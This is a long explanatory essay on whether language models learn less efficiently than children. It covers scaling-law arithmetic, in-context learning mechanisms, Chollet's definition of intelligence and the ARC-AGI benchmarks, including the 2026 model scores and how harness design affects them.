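Since 2023, a competition called BabyLM has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The usual test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the winners of the first three rounds and similar models. They found that models trained on realistic amounts of language generally do not reach human level on syntax, even though they learned under easier conditions than a child does. Most of the models went through their data three to ten times, so a model limited to 100 million words might process a billion. The winner of the second round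 mixed the official text with educational web pages and machine-generated text, and only about 10% of the mix was speech to children. Text written by a larger model could pass on some of what that model had learned from trillions of words. Making the data more childlike has had mixed effects on the scores.

Feng and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on transcripts of recordings from cameras that captured what children aged 6 to 36 months saw and heard in 20 English-speaking families. A model trained on one family's transcripts, which averaged 142,000 tokens, chose the grammatical sentence 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on all 2.8 million tokens reached 67%, but did much worse on tests of meaning. One test introduced an invented word for a kind of thing and checked whether the model inferred that this kind had the properties of the broader kind it belonged to,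 much as the child at the zoo infers that a zebra eats and sleeps. The model trained on all the families scored 50.5% on this test and 50.1% on everyday knowledge about objects, people and space.

Even the full set of transcripts contains less speech than most children hear by age three. Performance on the tests of meaning improved more with larger sets of artificial dialogue, up to 200 million words. But a later experiment suggests that models learn rather shallow patterns from very small datasets. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained a separate model on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Every model predicted speech from its own child's home better than speech from the others, and about 95% of the advantage came from words that were not in the model's training data. A much simpler program, which only counts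 sequences of up to five words, gave largely the same pattern of similarities between homes as the neural networks (correlation 0.91). Adding more families while keeping the number of words fixed improved prediction but did not clearly improve grammar.

So even with the same amount of language, standard language models learn less than children do. They pick up some grammar but very little about the world. However, these models had only transcripts, while a child who hears "zebra" is usually looking at one.

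### Why a bigger network would not be enough

The human brain is also much bigger than any language model. It has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Patel guesses that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, mostly the weights on their connections. Larger networks need less data to reach the same accuracy. Nobody knows whether a synapse does about as much as a parameter, but if it does, the data gap may close when networks grow twentyfold.

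Scaling laws allow a rough test of this. They predict a model's loss, its average error in guessing the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is its error on that token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these errors over all the tokens in a text, and it is lower for better models. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

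In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the error from the network's limited size, and the last term is the error from its limited data. An infinitely large network would have no size error, so it could reach the same loss with more data error.

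How much data this saves depends on how large the size error was. The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. A developer who wants the lowest loss for a given cost should increase both until a 1% increase in either reduces the loss equally, which happens when

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

At that point the size error is β/α times the data error, so the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data error. An infinitely large network trained on a smaller number of tokens *D′* reaches the same loss when

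B / D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B / D^β

and therefore

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives a saving of about 8.5 times. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published numbers did not fit the data properly and re-estimated α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37, which lowers the saving to 7.1 times. Patel makes the same argument and rounds the saving to ten.

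| Change to the network | Data saved, original constants | Data saved, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times as many parameters | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Infinitely many parameters | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| Infinitely many parameters, compared with a model given ten times the best amount of data for its size | 29 times | 29 times |

The last row matters because many developers train a small network on extra data to make it cheaper to run. Size then accounts for more of the network's error, so removing the limit on size saves more data. But a factor of 29 is still far below the thousands or more that the word counts suggest. With the original constants, an infinitely large network trained once on an adult's 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.6, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of 3%. The predicted loss for Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters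 and 1.4 trillion tokens, is 1.9, equivalent to a probability of about 14%.

This calculation extends the formula well beyond the networks it was fitted to and assumes ordinary training, in which the network sees each text once. A very large network trained differently might do better. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that brains are hugely oversized networks that learn in large, rapid steps from small and varied data, and that they therefore memorise badly but generalise well. He considers the idea unlikely. Frank's findings fit Patel's conclusion that people are on a different curve. Under the Chinchilla formula, each doubling of the data removes the same share of the remaining data error, a pattern that the GPT-2 models showed but the children did not.

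### Whether the comparison is fair

Many researchers think the raw counts exaggerate the difference because people do not start from nothing. The most common argument is that evolution is the human equivalent of pretraining, and childhood is only the last and smallest stage. Patel answers that the genome is too small for this. It contains about 3 billion letters, which he counts as 3 gigabytes, and only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. At two bits a letter, the genome is closer to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so evolution cannot have written anything like them into the genome. Patel thinks it is more likely that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good signals for the brain to learn from.

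The genome is too small to hold as much knowledge as a pretrained model, but it could hold a powerful prior, which can be as short as the handful of assumptions that the game-playing program EMPA starts with. Inherited drives such as curiosity could also be compact, and they would lead a child towards informative experiences. But this reply also supports part of Patel's argument. If evolution's contribution fits into a fraction of a gigabyte, then there is a better way of learning that current systems lack, and it is simple enough to write down.

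A child also takes in sights, sounds and touch. Estimates of how much data this adds vary widely with the method of counting. Patel allows for tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still well below what a language model reads. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 50 times as much data as the largest text collections contain. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second. Measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second, an eighth as much. Correcting for this and for the overlap between the two eyes gives about 300 terabytes by age 12, compared with 80 terabytes for a collection of 40 trillion tokens. Most of those 300 terabytes would be repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next.

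Patel responds to the sensory argument by noting that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. This is strong evidence against the idea that the volume of sensory data makes people intelligent, because nearly all of that data is visual. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. These cases are weaker evidence against the idea that some kind of physical experience matters. A blind child still handles objects, moves around, hears things fall and gets an immediate response to her actions, and no group of people has grown up with text alone. Anyone who counts sensory data for people would also have to count the images and video used to train current AI models.

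Patel's example of a practical skill is driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. He accepts that her previous 16 years also prepared her, but says that even counting those, she has had 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. Judging by miles on the road, this is roughly right for Tesla but too high for Waymo. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is nearly 7 million hours, or about 70 times as many. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software, which at the same speed is around 3,700 times as many hours. The companies may not train on every mile, and both also use simulated driving.

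The cars also have a disadvantage unrelated to learning, because their network has to run on a computer inside the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, which is about 3,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. Going by the scaling law, a network that small needs much more data, and no amount of data would bring its error below a certain level. The companies also need their cars to handle rare emergencies, which a new driver may not encounter for years.

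The teenager would probably still win a fairer contest. In such a contest, a general learning program would spend the equivalent of 16 years watching videos, reading and moving around in simulated worlds, and then get 20 hours in a real car. No published system has learned to drive well this way, even though it would spare the companies an enormous amount of data collection. Robotics has a similar problem. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but Patel points out that millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complicated, open-ended work.

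Patel's best argument is that models still need a lot of data to learn new skills after pretraining. He reports that AI companies pay hundreds of specialists per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes, for tasks as narrow as turning old documents into tidy Word files. In reinforcement learning, the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. If the trillions of tokens used in pretraining merely brought a model to where evolution and childhood bring a person, it should need little further training for each new skill, like an educated adult picking up a new programming language.

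The earlier objections do not apply to this comparison, because both learners have a rich prior. The attempts are a doubtful measure, though. The model generates them, and only the task and the marking come from outside, so they resemble practice more than reading. A model can also learn a new notation or the conventions of an unfamiliar piece of software from a single document in its input. Making a skill permanent and dependable by changing the weights takes much more training. Nobody seems to have compared this with the training a person needs for the same skills, and Patel's evidence consists largely of job advertisements and the revenue of the firms that supply the data. AI companies have also had little reason to make training more efficient. Patel argues that they can profit from inefficient learners, since they train a model once and then use it in billions of conversations.

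### Getting more from less data

Researchers have found ways to train programs on much less data. Shengjie Wang and colleagues built EfficientZero V2 (2024) to learn Atari video games from 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play. The program learns a world model, an internal representation of how the game works that it uses to predict what will happen. Before each move, it tries out several possibilities in this model. It also revisits old experience as its understanding improves and learns more from it.

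EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 over 26 games, with a median of 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The program and the human testers had each practised for about two hours, so this is one of the few comparisons in which both had about equal experience with the task. The program did better than the human on 15 of the games but failed badly on some of the others. In Private Eye, a detective game in which a player must explore for a long time before earning any points, it scored about 100 to the human's 70,000. Knowing what doors, clues and thieves are helps people most in games like this.

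Dreamer 4, by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap (2025), learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without ever playing the game. The task takes thousands of steps in the right order. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict video from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, and then practised inside its own predictions. An earlier system that did worse had used about 100 times as much data. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the players' key presses, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it needed to know about the effects of actions. A person can learn to find diamonds in far fewer than 2,500 hours, but already knows what digging is before starting.

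The savings for language are smaller so far. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Further repetition helps less and less. Artificial data can help too, even when it has no meaning. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee and colleagues first trained a network to predict patterns in a grid that changed according to hidden rules. The rules were different each time, so the network had to infer them from the earlier patterns. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned ordinary text about 1.5 times as fast. Starting with ten times as much web text instead helped less.

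A model can also generate some of its own training data. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to write one from the other. They then used the model to generate new documents on the same themes. Adding these to the training data gave up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given.

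Most of these methods need less data because they use more computation, whether for planning, simulating experience, or rereading and rewriting text. While new text was plentiful, collecting more of it was usually cheaper, so part of the data gap reflects developers' choice to save money on computation rather than use less data. For language, the known methods reduce the data needed by a factor in the single or low double digits, which is not enough to bring trillions of tokens down to a few hundred million.

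### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Evidence from the largest models became available in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The losses are for base models, which have only been through pretraining, and were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to giving the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

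Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying the model or its data by a larger factor, so the faster fall means that something changed in 2026.

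OpenAI plotted loss against the date, so the graph does not show whether the models began to learn more from each token. Loss also falls when a developer uses a bigger network, more text or better text. Raschka would like to see the same graph with the amount of computing on the horizontal axis, but that would still not separate the effects of data and network size. Measuring sample efficiency would require knowing how many distinct tokens each model learned from.

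More computing power is a plausible explanation for much of the change. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then quickly used computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a pattern consistent with this, in which GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. But gw's explanation does not exclude methods that make better use of data, since two years of research could well include them.

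Better data is another likely cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published recipe for building a model and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Newer text reduced the computing needed to reach the same scores by a factor of 12.0, while newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The models were tiny compared with OpenAI's, and the experiments end before the acceleration. They still show how much a learner can seem to improve when the improvement is really in its training text. OpenAI's test might be especially sensitive to this because it consists of code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unexciting choices that can produce gains.

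Some of the change could also be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports concerns that the sample of unseen code is small and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which alters the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from the way the measurements were made. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what the finished systems can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. The reverse seems to have happened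 in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break to match the one in the loss. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

OpenAI's record is thus good evidence that pretraining is still improving quickly, but more computing and better text could account for all of the improvement. The published figure that comes closest to measuring better learning methods is the 3.7-fold gain Patel and Han found over six years. That gain is a saving in computing, and the saving in data may be different, but it is very small beside a gap of thousands or more.

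## Learning an unfamiliar task on the spot

A language model needs trillions of tokens of pretraining, but afterwards it can learn some tasks from a few lines of text. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers gave the model definitions of invented words and asked it to use them in sentences. After reading that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about a child doing this. Learning of this kind, which doesn't change the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

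### How a model uses the examples in its input

Each layer of a language model contains components called attention heads. For each token, a head computes how relevant every earlier token is and copies over information from the most relevant ones.

The best-understood part of in-context learning is a pair of attention heads that together continue repeated patterns. Suppose an article mentions a Dr Okafor near the beginning, and the model has just reached another "Dr". A head in an early layer has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Okafor" records that "Dr" came just before. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, matches the current "Dr" with that position and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. This works even for a name that never appeared in training, because the heads apply a general rule that if B followed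 A earlier, B is likely to follow A again.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that induction heads form during a fairly short period early in training, and that models become much better at using earlier text during the same period. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes coincided.

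A model that reads "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" can answer "Lima" even though "Lima" is nowhere in the input, so copying can't explain the answer. In 2023, Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson recorded a model's internal activity at the final arrow of lists like this one. They then inserted that activity into the model as it processed a single new item with no examples. The model usually still did the right task. It had condensed the examples into a vector, a list of numbers, that encoded something like "give the capital".

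Eric Todd and colleagues traced such vectors to a small number of attention heads. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2025 that disabling these heads damages learning from examples more than disabling induction heads does, particularly in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so simple copying may be a step toward representing a task more abstractly.

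### Why it takes so much earlier training

A new network with random weights has no such heads and learns nothing useful from its input. Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind tested in 2022 what kind of training produces this ability, using handwritten characters from Omniglot. Their network was given a sequence of labelled characters and had to label one more. When the training data contained only 100 kinds of character, the network mostly memorised their labels in its weights. When there were 1,600 kinds, and characters turned up several times in one sequence and then not for a long while, it learned to find a matching character in the input and copy its label, even for characters that were not in its training data. Ordinary text has both properties, since most words are rare and a rare word that appears once in an article often appears again a few lines later.

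The variety of training tasks matters too. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained networks on problems in which the answer was the sum of several numbers, each multiplied by a hidden constant. The input included some solved examples with the same constants. A network trained on only a small number of sets of constants answered every new problem as if its constants came from one of those sets. After training on tens of thousands of sets, a network could solve problems with constants that weren't in its training data, about as well as a standard statistical method.

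In both studies, gradually training the weights produced a procedure for learning quickly from the input. Pretraining plausibly does the same on a much larger scale, and the results suggest why a small or uniform collection of text would not be enough.

### Whether the model learns a concept or retrieves one

Some researchers doubt that in-context learning is really learning. They think the examples only indicate which task, among those the model already learned in training, it should perform. Sewon Min and colleagues found strong evidence for this in 2022. They gave models examples of tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable, but assigned the labels at random. Accuracy barely fell, although a model learning the task from those examples should have failed.

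In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google consistently reversed the labels, so that favourable reviews counted as "negative". Small models ignored the reversal, while large ones tended to follow it, even though it contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. Large models could also learn from arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". But the models already knew the difference between favourable and unfavourable reviews, so they only had to learn new names for it.

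A better test is a language the model doesn't know. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found, in their own experiments with these materials, that almost all of the benefit came from the translated sentences rather than the grammar's explanations. The model had learned something its weights did not contain, though mostly words and patterns rather than rules.

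Learning and retrieving overlap more than the two sides of the dispute suggest. In the number game, a person who settles on "powers of two" after four examples is also selecting an idea she could already form. The distinction matters less than how far a learner can go beyond familiar tasks by combining what it already knows.

Models that answer immediately seem to do poorly on unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of machine intelligence, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models with pretraining alone can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. In March 2026, such models still did badly on puzzles that take people about 30 seconds. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, do much better. Before answering, they write out a long train of thought that becomes part of their input, so they can propose a rule, check it against the examples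 and try another.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet designed those puzzles to test a definition he had proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can obtain almost any level of skill at one task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A program that beats every human chess player may be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires new skills. Without some weighting terms, his formula is:

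intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

A task counts only if the learner reaches a set level of skill. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a successful solution is missing from the simplest rule that fits the training cases. Priors are how much of the solution the learner already had, and experience is how much relevant information it received while learning. If two learners become equally good at a game, the one that knew less beforehand and practised less is more intelligent.

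Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is a guide to designing tests. A fair test should give every test taker about the same useful knowledge and the same small amount of experience, and then measure who succeeds.

### Puzzles with a few examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the test taker must work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should not reveal the rule for the next. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Here is one pair from a public puzzle, with ■ for a coloured cell.

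```
Input        Output

■ · ■        ■ · ■ · · · ■ · ■
· · ·        · · · · · · · · ·
· ■ ·        · ■ · · · · · ■ ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · ■ · ■ · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · ■ · · · ·
```

Each coloured cell of the input has become a small copy of the whole input, and each empty cell has become an empty block. Most people see this rule after one or two example pairs, although they have probably never met it before.

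For years, computers did poorly on such puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly adjusts a network's weights using the examples in each puzzle. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when given far more computing power.

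ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle, so that people needed about five minutes to solve one. At its launch, language models without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning models scored in the single digits, according to ARC Prize (2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with a score of 91.25%, using a system that ran offline on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

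The tests became less informative as scores rose. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 mentioned the standard ARC colours in its reasoning, such as green for 3, even though its input contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. It must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. A company could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct reasoning. The model would then start with much more prior knowledge than the test assumes, and its score would overstate its intelligence as Chollet defines it.

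### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so an object that works as a key in a game doesn't look like one. They also avoided resemblance to existing games.

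In one of the games, cd82, the screen shows a container and, at the top left, a pattern. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce the pattern by turning the container the right way before dipping it. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all six levels.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. An action is a key press or click that the game receives, while thinking, writing notes and running code are free. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and an AI model takes *a*, its score for the level is

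(h / a)^2

up to a maximum of 115%. A model that takes ten times as many actions as people scores 1%. Later levels count for more, the total for a game cannot exceed 100%, and a model must stop once it has used five times the human number of actions. Finishing every level just within this limit would give a score of 4%. Scores below 1% therefore mean that a model failed to finish nearly all the levels, and was not merely slow.

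The figure for people comes from testing nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, about ten for each game. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the standard. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize switched in April 2026 to the median of those who finished the level, because one lucky early choice could set the standard under the old rule. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, but a score of 100% now means matching a typical successful player.

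ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. This does not mean that a typical person can finish them all. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, the easier part of the test, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

### The scores in 2026

At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%. Progress was slow until July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this figure scandalous for a model so impressive at mathematics and programming. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions and 99.9% under conditions OpenAI had designed for its models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest results, released on December 4.

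| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move, it keeps the model's written reply, including any notes, but not its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's harness also keeps the reasoning, and it has the model condense the record when it grows too long for the model's input, a step called compaction.

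Before Astra appeared, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these two features roughly tripled GPT-5.6's results. No leading model had got past the first level of cd82 in the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two features. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is therefore misleading. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Constantin also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

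The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness and the reasoning setting at "none", but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. This makes sense if the model learns each game in context. It loses any information that leaves its input, so a model in the standard harness must keep writing down everything it has learned, and one missing detail can make it fail the level.

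The standard harness is better for comparing companies. OpenAI's harness is closer to the conditions in which people played, because people could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and it adds no information about the games. ARC Prize had planned to use only the standard conditions for its official ranking, but since Astra's release it has reported both scores.

Harnesses that researchers design for these games can raise scores greatly, but not always. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and plan with it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public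 games, compared with 13% in the standard harness. Part of the gain came from rerunning games that had low first scores, with more reasoning, and keeping the better result. Even so, in July Sol evidently already had most of what it needed to learn these games, but it did not organise the work well without help.

### How earlier models failed and what Astra did

ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games to find out why models from the spring of 2026 had scored so badly. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the most common problem was a failure to turn correct observations into a correct understanding of the whole game. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container, dip it and reproduce the pattern, and it scored 0% on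 the game.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation and another game as Breakout, then wasted its moves testing rules that did not apply. People in the experiments on video game priors made a similar mistake when they assumed that a princess must be the goal. A prior from thousands of existing games hurts performance in a game designed to be unlike them.

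Winning a level did not always help either. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets, having formed a definite but false theory from its first success. In the terms of the number game, it gave one hypothesis too much weight too early. GPT-5.5 tended towards the opposite fault, spreading its belief over so many hypotheses that it mentioned the right one without settling on it.

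GPT-6 Astra kept more precise and compact notes than earlier models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a shorthand for each game. In a game with adjustable bars, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the bars of colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which point on the screen operated which control, where the player stood and which way it faced. Astra's notes described how the parts of a game work together, which the spring models had failed to identify.

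In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a path, then added programs for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen. This is close to what EMPA did, except that EMPA's designers supplied the language for describing games and the method of exploring them.

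Smaller systems can now work in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses a freely available Chinese model and runs offline on a single graphics card. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56% on the public ranking of the ARC-AGI-3 competition without training any weights on the test games.

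### Learning with fewer actions than people

In OpenAI's harness at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

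The comparison favours players who think at length before acting. People received a fixed fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished, so they had good reason to press a key and see what happened. A model can write thousands of words working out what a key probably does before pressing it. Some of Astra's advantage must come from reasoning about moves instead of trying them. Using less experience still counts as efficiency on Chollet's definition, and it matters wherever experiments are slow or dangerous. But the result doesn't show that Astra would learn faster than people who were trying to save moves.

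Astra's advantage in actions also required expensive computing. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The denominator in Chollet's formula includes prior knowledge as well as actions within the game. For Astra, prior knowledge means whatever it retained from its whole training that was useful in the games. The designers chose unfamiliar rules to try to make such knowledge useless, but general skills could still help, such as keeping careful records, testing one thing at a time or writing a search program.

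### Whether the result shows general intelligence

OpenAI presented Astra as the beginning of an era of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra's result a major milestone and a sudden large improvement, but declined to call the model AGI. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had announced that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and that he now expects AGI sooner, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

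Gary Marcus had argued for nearly a decade, often against hostile criticism, that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he regarded Astra's notes as a vindication. But he suspected that the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and would do best where a program can check the answer. He also objected that enthusiasts could try Astra before its release and sceptics could not. Reading the notes as a vindication concedes a good deal, because if a neural network can build a symbolic model when it needs one, its lack of built-in symbols is no longer a reason to think that it cannot. The games provide little evidence about whether it does so reliably on less tidy problems.

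The score may partly reflect the AI companies' preparation for the test. They had months to prepare, and a company could train a model on thousands of games it had made in the same style. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot rule this out. The competitions show that preparation can raise a system's score without making it generally intelligent. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch for the purpose, scored 36% on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2.

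Preparation explains success on ARC-AGI-3 less well than on the older puzzles. The 55 games in the official test are not public, and their designers deliberately made them different from the public games and harder. Like a person who has played video games for years, a model that had practised on similar games would look for controls, goals and hidden mechanisms, but it would still have to work out what each key did in a new game. Such practice would make Astra less impressive as a general learner, but it would not mean that Astra had memorised the answers.

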